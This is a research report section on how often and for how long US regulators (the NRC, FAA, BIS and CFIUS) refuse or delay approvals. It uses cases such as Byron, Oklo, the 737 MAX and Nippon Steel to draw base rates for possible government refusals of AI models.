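"Suspended" here means that the review stopped before a decision, not that the government shut down a working reactor.

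The NRC denied a licence for Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland because the French company EDF wholly owned the applicant, UniStar, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts foreign ownership of reactors. Utility Dive described this as the first denial of a commercial reactor that the NRC had upheld. UniStar later withdrew the application, so the NRC's table lists it as withdrawn rather than denied. If this counts as a denial, the NRC refused one of the 18 applications, or 6%. Including Oklo's 2020 application, which the NRC also denied, the total is two of 19, or 11%.

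Even the higher figure explains little about how many reactors were built. Companies started building only four of the 14 licensed reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and finished only the two at Vogtle. So 26 of the 28 proposed reactors, or 93%, never produced power, although the NRC had refused only one of them. Companies may have withdrawn some applications because they expected the NRC to refuse them, but that can't explain the 12 licensed reactors that never ran.

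### Byron: a refusal that lasted nine months

Byron is a two-reactor plant in northern Illinois. In early 1982, when its owner, Commonwealth Edison, had built much of it, NRC inspectors found faults in how the company's contractors had qualified and certified their own quality inspectors. The NRC inspectors found no serious construction defects, but the contractors' inspectors might have missed something dangerous as a result of those faults.

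The company responded with a large programme of rechecking, described in the appeal ruling attached to Fitzgerald's *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (1985). Properly certified inspectors repeated the checks that each sampled inspector had made in the first 90 days on the job. The original inspector passed if the new results agreed with at least 95% of the old ones on objective features, such as dimensions, and 90% on the appearance of welds, which takes more judgment. If an inspector failed, the company rechecked their next 90 days of work, and after a second failure, all the rest.

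In January 1984 the licensing board refused Byron an operating licence because Commonwealth Edison had not made sure its contractors' inspectors were competent. It did not conclude that the plant was badly built or that the company could not maintain good quality control. The board had seen only preliminary results from the programme, and the final ones arrived the next month.

The company appealed. In May an appeal board agreed that there was still too much doubt to approve the plant, but ruled that the licensing board should have waited for the final results, and sent the case back. Evidence at the new hearing showed that all the inspectors from the three contractors under examination had passed for objective features, though five had failed their first test on welds. Engineers from the firm that designed the plant concluded that none of the discrepancies affected safety, but the company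 repaired some anyway. Local groups opposing the licence doubted that the programme could show how well the contractors had built the plant.

The licensing board reversed its decision on 16 October. Two weeks later the NRC issued a licence to load fuel and run the reactor at up to 5% of full power, and the appeal board upheld the reversal in December. During the roughly nine months that the refusal lasted, the company mostly added evidence about work it had already done. An AI developer that was refused clearance because its safety tests were incomplete might also be able to get the decision reversed by supplying more evidence, without retraining the model.

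### Oklo: a denial for missing information

Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 to build and run a small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. NRC staff found significant gaps in the application but accepted it anyway that June under a new two-step process. They planned to spend five months getting the missing information before scheduling a full review.

Two problems remained, both with Oklo's new methods. One method identified the worst accident that could credibly happen, and the other determined which parts of the plant were essential to safety. Oklo maintained that no safety-grade equipment was needed to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The staff wanted to see the technical analysis behind that conclusion, but considered Oklo's answers too conceptual. In December 2020 Oklo asked the staff to pause the review. It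 submitted two reports on its methods in July 2021 and revised them in October, but the staff found neither version complete enough to review.

On 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC's staff denied the application because they had not received enough information to judge whether the reactor was safe. The commissioners did not vote on the application. The denial was "without prejudice", which left Oklo free to apply again.

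Oklo has since made progress on its Idaho reactor through a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy authorises reactors. It broke ground in September 2025, and the department approved the project's preliminary safety analysis in June 2026, while Oklo continued to seek an NRC licence for later commercial operation, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). Groves, a smaller Oklo test reactor in Texas, has already achieved criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, according to Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026). In November the company signed contracts for fuel that would supply a planned group of reactors in Ohio, partly paid for by Meta, according to Oklo (2026).

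The NRC denied the first Aurora application, but the company and its Idaho project continued. A forecast of lasting refusals should therefore consider that another agency might approve what the first one turned down.

### Review times and the 18-month limit

The table gives the time from application to approval for seven of the eight combined licences and for the three construction permits the NRC issued in 2026 for advanced commercial reactors. The older dates come from *new nuclear plant status*, compiled by the industry's trade association (NEI), and from the NRC's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*. The second column of months counts from when the NRC accepted the application or formally began its review.

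| Plant | Applied | Approved | Months from application | Months from acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | March 2008 | February 2012 | 46 | 44 |
| Fermi 3 | September 2008 | May 2015 | 79 | 77 |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 101 | 98 |
| Levy 1 and 2 | July 2008 | October 2016 | 99 | 97 |
| Lee 1 and 2 | December 2007 | December 2016 | 108 | 106 |
| North Anna 3 | November 2007 | June 2017 | 114 | 112 |
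| Turkey Point 6 and 7 | June 2009 | April 2018 | 105 | 103 |
| Kemmerer 1 | March 2024 | March 2026 | About 24 | 22 |
| Clinch River | May 2025 | September 2026 | About 16 | 14 |
| Long Mott | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19–20 | About 18 |

The median for the seven older licences is 101 months, or more than eight years. All seven companies applied within two years of each other, so the licences issued last were bound to have taken longest. Their longer times are therefore not in themselves evidence that the NRC became slower between 2012 and 2018.

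The three recent reviews were much faster, but they led only to construction permits, and each company must still apply for an operating licence. The figures also exclude work before the application, which took years for Kemmerer, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Oklo, by contrast, had held only limited talks with NRC staff before it applied.

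In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, Trump told the NRC to write fixed deadlines into its rules within 18 months. Under these deadlines, the NRC has at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, half its earlier standard schedule of 36 months for a combined licence. The NRC can pause the countdown only if the applicant is at fault. If the NRC misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect, but the company does not automatically get a licence.

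Clinch River, a small reactor planned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), is well within the limit. The NRC finished its review four months ahead of its own schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). It is less clear whether the NRC met the limit for Long Mott, a plant that the chemical company Dow is planning with the reactor developer X-energy. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency had met its 18-month schedule for the plant, but the permit came more than 19 months after the application. Under the order, the clock starts at "the first required step in the regulatory process", which could mean either the company's application or the NRC's acceptance of it.

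The permit for Kemmerer, TerraPower's planned plant in Wyoming, took longer than 18 months on either measure, but TerraPower applied more than a year before the order. The NRC first aimed to finish in August 2026, then moved the target to the end of 2025. It approved the permit on 4 March 2026, about two months after the new target and five months before the old one. The staff had finished their safety evaluation on 1 December, and the Commission's review, hearing and vote took another three months, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*.

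Trump's order cannot account for all of the improvement. A year before he signed it, the NRC had already planned to review Kemmerer in 27 months. X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, partly credited reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

### Strict regulation or poor economics

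The Trump administration blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. In its executive order, it contrasts the 133 reactors authorised by 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. It accuses the agency of guarding against tiny risks while ignoring the harm of having less nuclear power, and argues that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews. Complaints about delay go back decades. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described a "licensing logjam" that was getting worse as courts expanded the public's right to hearings.

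The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished building it in 1984 but did not get permission to run it at full power until 1989, because state and local governments refused to support an evacuation plan. The NRC eventually changed its rules so that the company could write its own plan, but the plant never entered commercial service. Shoreham was already more than ten years late and almost 75 times over its original budget when construction ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The evacuation dispute therefore cannot explain most of the overrun, although earlier regulatory demands may have contributed to it.

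The evidence for economic causes is stronger for the applications filed from 2007 to 2009. Nine of the 18 were on hold in October 2015 for the utilities' own reasons, according to the Department of Energy's *Quarterly Nuclear Deployment Scorecard* (2015). Some utilities also depended on a design whose manufacturer had stopped seeking certification. Four of the eight withdrawn applications were for the US-EPR, designed by the French company Areva, and nobody got a licence to build one.

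The reactors that reached construction were extremely expensive. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned its two new reactors after spending nearly $10 billion, and the cost of the pair at Vogtle more than doubled from an original estimate of $14 billion, according to Beyond Nuclear's *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*. Beyond Nuclear campaigns against nuclear power, but the licensing record supports its account. Companies held licences for ten other reactors and started building none of them. Duke Energy's licence for the Levy plant ended in April 2018, 18 months after the NRC issued it.

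Slow reviews may still have helped to end some of these projects. The four reactors that reached construction were among the first to get licences, and none of those licensed from 2015 onwards did. Perhaps the later licences arrived after the plants had stopped making financial sense, or utilities that were less keen to build let their reviews take longer. The dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Regulation also affects construction costs through the equipment and quality checks it requires.

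The permits of 2026 are a better test of whether slow licensing keeps reactors from being built, because the NRC issued them quickly. TerraPower began building Kemmerer in April, less than two months after the NRC approved it, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). TVA has set no construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay. Dow does not expect to consider even a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott until 2027, and says its decision will depend partly on whether the plant is competitive and affordable. If TVA and Dow decide not to build, slow licensing will be a poor explanation.

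## Aircraft and rockets: the US Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs and licenses commercial rocket launches. It rarely refuses either permanently, but Boeing's three newest jets are all at least six years late. The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a launch license, and the agency usually meets that limit. It has no comparable deadline for aircraft.

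### How an aircraft design wins approval

A type certificate is the FAA's confirmation that an aircraft design meets its safety standards. The manufacturer applies and agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet, including special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. They also agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

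The company first makes its own test flights. The FAA must then authorise the next stage, in which its pilots join in and the flights begin to count towards certification. The agency can refuse if it thinks the design isn't ready. A new version of an existing aircraft can get an amended certificate, which lets the FAA concentrate on what has changed.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve many of the test plans and results on its behalf. The agency itself handles the items it considers new or critical. This saves time, but the employees doing the checks work for a company that wants to deliver the aircraft. By the time the FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, it had left most of the checking to Boeing's staff.

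### The 737 MAX grounding

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and reminded pilots how to respond. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and most other countries followed. The FAA waited until 13 March to do so, when new evidence linked the two flights. In 2026, by contrast, the US government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak, before any known disaster.

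Boeing expected to have new software ready within weeks, but the grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. In June 2019 FAA pilots in a simulator found that a computer fault could push the nose down and that correcting it took too long. Boeing redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers would check each other. Engineers also found wiring that might short-circuit. Certification flights began only at the end of June 2020, and the FAA then asked for public comments on the changes before lifting the grounding order on 18 November.

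MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and cannot overpower the pilot. Before flying passengers again, airlines had to install the new software, move the wiring, train their MAX pilots in a simulator and test-fly each parked aircraft. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of approving each newly built MAX for flight. Other regulators made their own decisions, with Europe clearing the MAX in January 2021 and Chinese airlines not resuming flights until January 2023.

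A later grounding was much shorter. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It approved an inspection and repair procedure 18 days later. This time mechanics could check for loose or missing bolts, whereas in the earlier grounding Boeing had needed to redesign MCAS. How long a suspension lasts therefore depends heavily on whether the owner can repair the product or the maker has to redesign it.

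Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. After the panel accident, the FAA ordered Boeing to produce a plan within 90 days to fix its quality problems. In testimony, the FAA also listed an independent analysis of possible reforms to delegation among its actions.

### Three late jets

| Aircraft | Original target for first delivery | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 7 | 2019 | Certified between July and October 2026 |
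| 737 MAX 10 | 2020 | Certified in October 2026; first delivery due in 2027 |
| 777-9, the first 777X | 2020 | Not certified; testing due to continue into 2027 |

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 10 after years of delay, as Ryan (2026) reported on 20 October in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, writes that the first will go to the Canadian airline WestJet and that the MAX 10 is the last of the MAX family to win approval. The MAX 7 was still waiting at the time of July's Farnborough air show, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-7 And -10 Certification Looms As 777-9 Tests Continue*, so the FAA must have approved it after the show but before the MAX 10.

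The FAA approved the MAX 7 about 90 months after the March 2019 grounding. The grounding lasted for the first 20 of those months. For roughly the next 38, Boeing worked through safety assessments that the FAA now examined much more closely. In September 2022 the agency complained that many of the MAX 7's assessments were still unfinished.

The last 32 months or so followed a dispute over a design fault. The system that keeps ice off the engine inlets could overheat them in dry air, and pieces might then break off and hit the aircraft. In late 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 and let it fix the fault later. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, under pressure from Congress after the panel accident, and had to redesign the system before the MAX 7 could be certified. The MAX 8 and 9 kept flying with the same fault, under a rule limiting how long pilots could use the system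 in dry air. The FAA never ruled on the request, so its record shows no refusal.

The same problems held up the MAX 10. It also faced a law that required modern cockpit alerts on any airliner certified after December 2022. Congress lifted the deadline that month, but required Boeing to add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet after the MAX 10's approval. Ryan reports that the approval has now triggered those requirements.

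The reasons for the 777X's delay changed over time. Problems with its GE9X engines delayed the first flight until January 2020. In December 2020 a test aircraft pitched without pilot input. The FAA refused to let certification flights begin in May 2021, citing this incident and unfinished software and data. It gave permission in July 2024, 38 months later. Cracked engine-mounting parts then stopped test flights for several months, and a strike halted much of Boeing's production. When Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027, it blamed slow progress through certification and said there was no new technical fault.

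In September 2026 Boeing warned of further delays to the 777X, according to dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that the aircraft's GE9X engines still lacked approval. Dexter (2026), in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, also attributes the delay to the engines and says that testing will move into 2027. The FAA first certified the GE9X in 2020, so the missing approval probably concerns later changes to the engine.

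The FAA's share of these delays can't be measured precisely. It demanded more proof after the MAX crashes, which caused some of the delay. But most of the specific obstacles were faults in the aircraft or engines, or gaps in Boeing's evidence. Even if the FAA had acted promptly at every step, it would probably have approved all three jets years late.

### Launch licences and the 180-day limit

For rockets, the FAA judges whether a launch or re-entry would endanger the public, not whether the mission will succeed. It also reviews the payload, insurance, and effects on the environment, national security and foreign policy. Companies must consult the agency before they apply. The 180-day review period begins only when the FAA accepts an application as complete enough to review, and the agency can pause it while waiting for missing information, according to the Congressional Research Service's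 *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

Kelvin Coleman, who then ran the FAA's commercial space office, told Congress that the agency had made 49 licence determinations in 11 years and took an average of 151 days to issue a new licence (Coleman, *Risks and Rewards*, 2024). He also said that all but one of the reviews, or 98%, had met the time limit, according to the Space Foundation's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee Hearing* (2024).

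The FAA's record was weaker at first under newer rules, known as Part 450, which took effect in March 2021 and let companies choose how to meet many safety standards. By June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under them and denied one application, the Congressional Research Service found. Two of the eight licence reviews had exceeded 180 days, an on-time rate of 75%, though from very few cases. FAA officials blamed the delays on difficult or incomplete applications and expected reviews to speed up with experience.

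The consultation before an application can take longer than the review itself. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, told Congress that the consultation had lasted years for some companies. Another witness, Mike French, suggested a "chess clock" that would run against whichever side was holding the application. The clock would show how much of a delay the regulator had caused, which the present figures cannot show.

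Launch totals are a poor guide to how often the FAA approves licence applications, because one licence can cover many flights. The agency licensed 982 launches and re-entries from 1989 to 2025, including a record 204 in fiscal 2025, according to the FAA (2026). SpaceX made 161 of that year's 195 launches. Eight of the 204 operations ended in a mishap, after which the FAA can stop further flights, even under a valid licence, until the company has dealt with the cause.

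### Varda's capsule in orbit

Varda Space Industries, a Californian start-up, makes drug ingredients in weightlessness and brings them back to Earth in a capsule. It launched its first capsule on 12 June 2023 and hoped to land it at a military range in Utah that summer. Varda did not yet have a licence for the return, but the rules then allowed it to launch without one.

On 6 September the FAA denied Varda's re-entry application because the company had not shown that it met the requirements. The Air Force had also declined to let Varda use the range at that time. Two days later, Varda asked the FAA to reconsider. The company said the capsule was healthy and the main difficulty was getting the FAA, the range and Varda to agree on a plan. It also began arranging an alternative landing site in Australia.

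The FAA granted the licence on 14 February 2024, 161 days after the denial, and the capsule landed in Utah a week later after more than eight months in orbit. Varda could not rebuild the capsule in orbit, so the approval must have depended on new analysis, procedures or agreements. In April 2024 the FAA announced that companies would need permission for re-entry before launching a vehicle designed to return to Earth.

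The one denial recorded by June 2025 was probably Varda's, since the company had applied under the new rules. If so, the eight licences include Varda's later approval, and the FAA initially refused one of eight projects (12.5%) and none permanently.

### Starship's fifth flight

SpaceX already had a licence for Starship, its largest rocket, but needed it changed for the fifth test flight because it wanted to catch the returning booster with mechanical arms on the launch tower. The company said the vehicle had been ready since August 2024 but that approval would not come until at least November, according to AVweb's *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*. It had expected a decision in September.

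SpaceX blamed unnecessary environmental reviews. The FAA replied that the company had changed its flight plan and submitted new information in mid-August, which showed that the booster's sonic boom would affect a larger area. The agency therefore had to consult wildlife officials again. During the dispute, the agency also proposed $633,009 in fines against SpaceX over two launches in 2023.

The FAA approved the flight on 12 October, about six weeks earlier than it had forecast, and Starship flew the next day. SpaceX had waited about ten weeks from when it said it was ready. The FAA's clearance process and SpaceX's late changes both contributed to that delay. Coleman's 151-day average covers only new licences, not changes to existing ones. A similar statistic for AI might omit reviews of updated models, even if those were the most common kind.

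### Faster reviews before the latest reforms

The average review took 93 days in the two years to September 2025, according to the FAA. That is 38% less than the earlier average of 151 days, although the two periods overlap by about a year. The agency also said it had "consistently met" the 180-day limit during those two years. That is hard to reconcile with the second late review, which appears to have come after Coleman's testimony in September 2024.

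President Trump's August 2025 order to ease launch licensing cannot explain much of the improvement, because it came less than a month before the FAA published the 93-day figure. More staff, clearer guidance and greater experience with the new rules are more likely causes. Companies may also have done more of the work during consultation, a period the average does not include.

By March 2026, when the old licensing rules ended, the FAA had issued 14 licences under the new ones, including some for established rockets such as SpaceX's Falcon 9 (FAA, 2026). One licence can now cover several sites and types of mission, which should reduce the number of requests. Regulators and launch companies on an industry panel agreed that licensing had become much better, according to Aerospace America's *Pushing the envelope*. Yet in its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, the FAA asks for 70 more commercial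 space inspectors, partly to deal with a licensing backlog.

Most of the further changes are still proposals. In July the FAA proposed letting itself waive requirements from 13 federal laws, many of them environmental, according to its *LIFTOFF* (2026). Such a waiver might have shortened the dispute over Starship's sonic boom. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* describes five more proposals made in October, including one to combine three safety analyses into one.

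In November the US Department of Transportation proposed three more changes, finalised minor technical corrections and promised a larger overhaul in 2027, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that the public has until 9 December to comment on the proposals. Any effect of these proposals on review times will therefore not show up before 2027.

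## Exports and foreign takeovers: national-security licensing

Regulators of medicines, reactors and aircraft mainly consider whether a product is safe. Officials who license exports and review foreign takeovers also consider who will end up with it, and they may rely on intelligence that the applicant never sees. They rarely refuse outright. They deny about 2% of export applications, and presidents have decided under 1% of takeover cases in the past decade. Far more applicants withdraw, get their application back without a decision, or wait. This record matters for AI because the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

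### How officials decide on an export licence

American companies need a licence to export many goods, programs and designs that have both civilian and military uses. The requirement depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Companies apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

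The table gives the time limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the rules for handling applications.

| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to other agencies | 9 |
| The other agencies make their recommendations | 30 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| An agency that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 |
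| That committee votes | 11 |
| An agency can appeal again, to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 |
| The board, chaired by the commerce secretary, votes | 11 |
| An agency that still objects can appeal to the president | 5 |

These steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for BIS to settle an application or send it to the president. The rules set no deadline for the president. BIS can pause the time limit while it waits for the applicant's answers, checks a foreign buyer or consults another government. If another agency doesn't respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. The applicant does not automatically get a licence if BIS is late.

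In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 disputes, under 2% of all cases, and 45 of them went on to the next committee.

BIS can approve an application, often with conditions. Before denying one, BIS sends the company a letter that gives its reasons, as far as national security allows, and describes any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final after 45 days unless BIS decides otherwise.

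BIS can also return an application without action, sometimes because the company did not need a licence and sometimes because it left out essential information. If the company applies again, BIS treats this as a new application and restarts the 90 days. A return can therefore mean that no licence is needed, that the application needs more work or, in practice, that it has been refused.

### Outcomes, and the separate record for China

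The figures below for fiscal 2020 and 2021 come from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The later figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal years 2023 and 2025.

| Period | Applications processed | Approved | Returned | Denied | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 86.3% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 23 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 86.0% | 12.3% | 1.7% | 26 |
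| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | – | – | – | 62 |

Fiscal 2023 appears to be the latest year with a full breakdown, since the newest report gives processing times but not outcomes. The rate of adverse first decisions in fiscal 2023 was between 2% and 15%, depending on how many of the returned applications needed a licence.

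Exports to China face closer scrutiny. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, BIS approved 17,801 of 24,048 applications to export there, or 74%, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated an average approval rate for those years of about 92% excluding returned applications and 73% including them. In fiscal 2022, applications involving China took an average of 77 days, compared with 40 for all applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

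CSET warns that these rates combine sensitive technology with ordinary goods that BIS can approve quickly. Companies also rarely apply when they expect a denial.

Licence applications involving the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies generally cannot supply without a licence, give a closer view of sensitive cases. From 2018 to 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving Chinese organisations on the list, or 67%, according to figures reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024). The approval rate was much lower by value. In 2021 BIS approved $222 billion of nearly $560 billion in such applications, or about 40%, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). A frontier model would be unusually valuable and sensitive, so the value figures may be the better guide.

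A regulator can approve most applications even when its official policy is to refuse them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security was supposed to presume denial of licences for the Chinese technology company Huawei. Yet over several months in 2020 and 2021, it approved about 69% of 169 Huawei applications, returned 48 and denied only two outright, according to Mondaq.

A new administration can make such rates a poor basis for forecasting. BIS says it granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, or about 44 a month. From April to December 2025 it granted 16, fewer than two a month. BIS presents this as the end of "rubber-stamping", but doesn't say how many companies applied, so part of the fall could reflect fewer applications or longer waits. In January 2026 the administration loosened its policy on some advanced chips, replacing a presumption of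 denial with case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also impose one on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received, which takes effect as soon as it arrives. The letter can cover a particular customer or use as well as a product. BIS does not have to consult the public first and does not normally publish the letter.

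In August 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received a letter from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requiring a licence to sell its best chips to China. BIS issued a general rule that October. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 BIS sent another letter requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences, but two weeks later BIS had issued none, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

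The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on two powers, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. One lets BIS set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns exports that might help foreign military intelligence. HSF Kramer expects BIS to use more such letters for new models, which would make the requirements less stable and easier to reverse at short notice.

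The licensing statistics count applications and leave out these letters, which only create the need to apply. The 2% denial rate therefore doesn't measure how often BIS suddenly restricts a product that a company could previously sell. Outsiders can't calculate a base rate for the letters because they don't know how many BIS sends.

### The 2025 backlog

BIS put licence applications on hold in early February 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). By the end of the month, BIS was processing some again, but industry lawyers believed it was still holding the more sensitive ones, such as those for advanced technology going to China (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

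By August thousands of applications were waiting. One US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Marine Link's sources blamed resignations and the bureau's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, who they said had restricted staff contact with companies and other agencies. The following July, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit.

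The average processing time rose only from 60 days in 2024, before the hold, to 62 in 2025, although critics compare the 2025 figure with the 38 days of fiscal 2023. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also slowed reviews. But the average covers only applications that BIS processed, so it leaves out any that waited all year and were still undecided.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In a survey of 31 companies in early 2026, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days and a third reported more than 300, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 for the others. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents companies that trade with China.

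These surveys probably exaggerate the typical delay. CSIS's respondents were mostly large semiconductor companies, and those with bad experiences had more reason to reply. But chip licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. For sensitive technology, a long wait without an answer has recently been a greater risk than a formal denial, and the 90-day limit has done little to prevent such waits.

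### Reviews of foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Commerce. Filing is usually voluntary, but many companies file because officials cannot normally reopen a deal once CFIUS has cleared it.

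CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice and can then investigate for another 45, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can clear the deal with or without conditions, which it calls mitigation. Only the president can block a deal, and he has 15 days to decide. If CFIUS tells the companies that no conditions would resolve the security risk, they can withdraw before the case reaches him.

The newest annual report, which covers 2025, gives these outcomes for the 207 notices that year, according to CFIUS.

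| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 | 25% |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 | 5% |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 | 7% |
| Decided by the president | 2 | 1% |

CFIUS must have cleared most of the others without conditions. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) gives a higher mitigation rate, 12%, apparently because it also counts conditions on abandoned deals and temporary measures during reviews. CFIUS also assessed 140 short filings, called declarations, and cleared 92 of them (66%) within about 30 days.

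Withdrawing and refiling a notice restarts the clock and gives both sides another 90 days to negotiate, so CFIUS can meet every deadline on a deal that takes most of a year. Its figures also leave out the days when government shutdowns stopped the clock. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance (2026).

Counting refiled notices as separate deals makes failure look rarer than it is. Companies refiled 37 notices within 2025, so the 207 notices covered about 170 deals. According to A&O Shearman, companies abandoned seven deals because they couldn't agree on security terms with CFIUS. Including the two that went to the president, nine deals failed, or about 5%. The final share could be higher, because companies refiled another 14 notices in 2026.

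In both presidential cases, the buyer had already completed the purchase and the president ordered it to sell what it had bought, according to Dechert (2026). The closest AI equivalent would be suspending a released model. Over the ten years to 2025, presidents decided nine of 2,263 notices (0.4%), while companies withdrew 555 (25%).

### Nippon Steel and US Steel

The best-known recent presidential block of a foreign takeover lasted less than six months. In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt, and expected to complete the deal by September 2024. The United Steelworkers union opposed it, as did Biden and Trump, who were both campaigning in Pennsylvania, where US Steel has its headquarters.

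In August 2024 CFIUS warned Nippon Steel and US Steel that their deal could reduce American steel production. The companies withdrew their notice and filed again in September, which moved the deadline past the November election. Nippon Steel promised to invest $2.7 billion in US Steel's mills and later offered the government a veto over cuts in capacity. The CFIUS agencies could not agree whether this was enough, and in December they left the decision to Biden.

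Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on 3 January 2025. His order cited "credible evidence" that Nippon Steel might act against US national security, but did not describe the evidence. The companies sued three days later, arguing that Biden had decided for political reasons. In April Trump ordered a new review.

On 13 June Trump allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and they completed the deal five days later. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and to keep US Steel's Pittsburgh headquarters, an American chief executive and a board with a majority of US citizens. The government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

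The refusal had lasted 161 days, and Nippon Steel paid the price it had originally agreed. Its concessions were much larger than those it had offered before the block, but built on them. The change of president probably mattered at least as much as the concessions. A developer might likewise get a refused model cleared by accepting more government control, without changing the model much.

CFIUS lists two presidential decisions for 2024, one of which is almost certainly on Nippon Steel's purchase. The purchase was later approved, but that approval is not among the decisions listed for 2025, which were both orders to sell. Counting every presidential decision as a lasting refusal would therefore include a takeover that went ahead.

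### Forecasting when the reasons are secret

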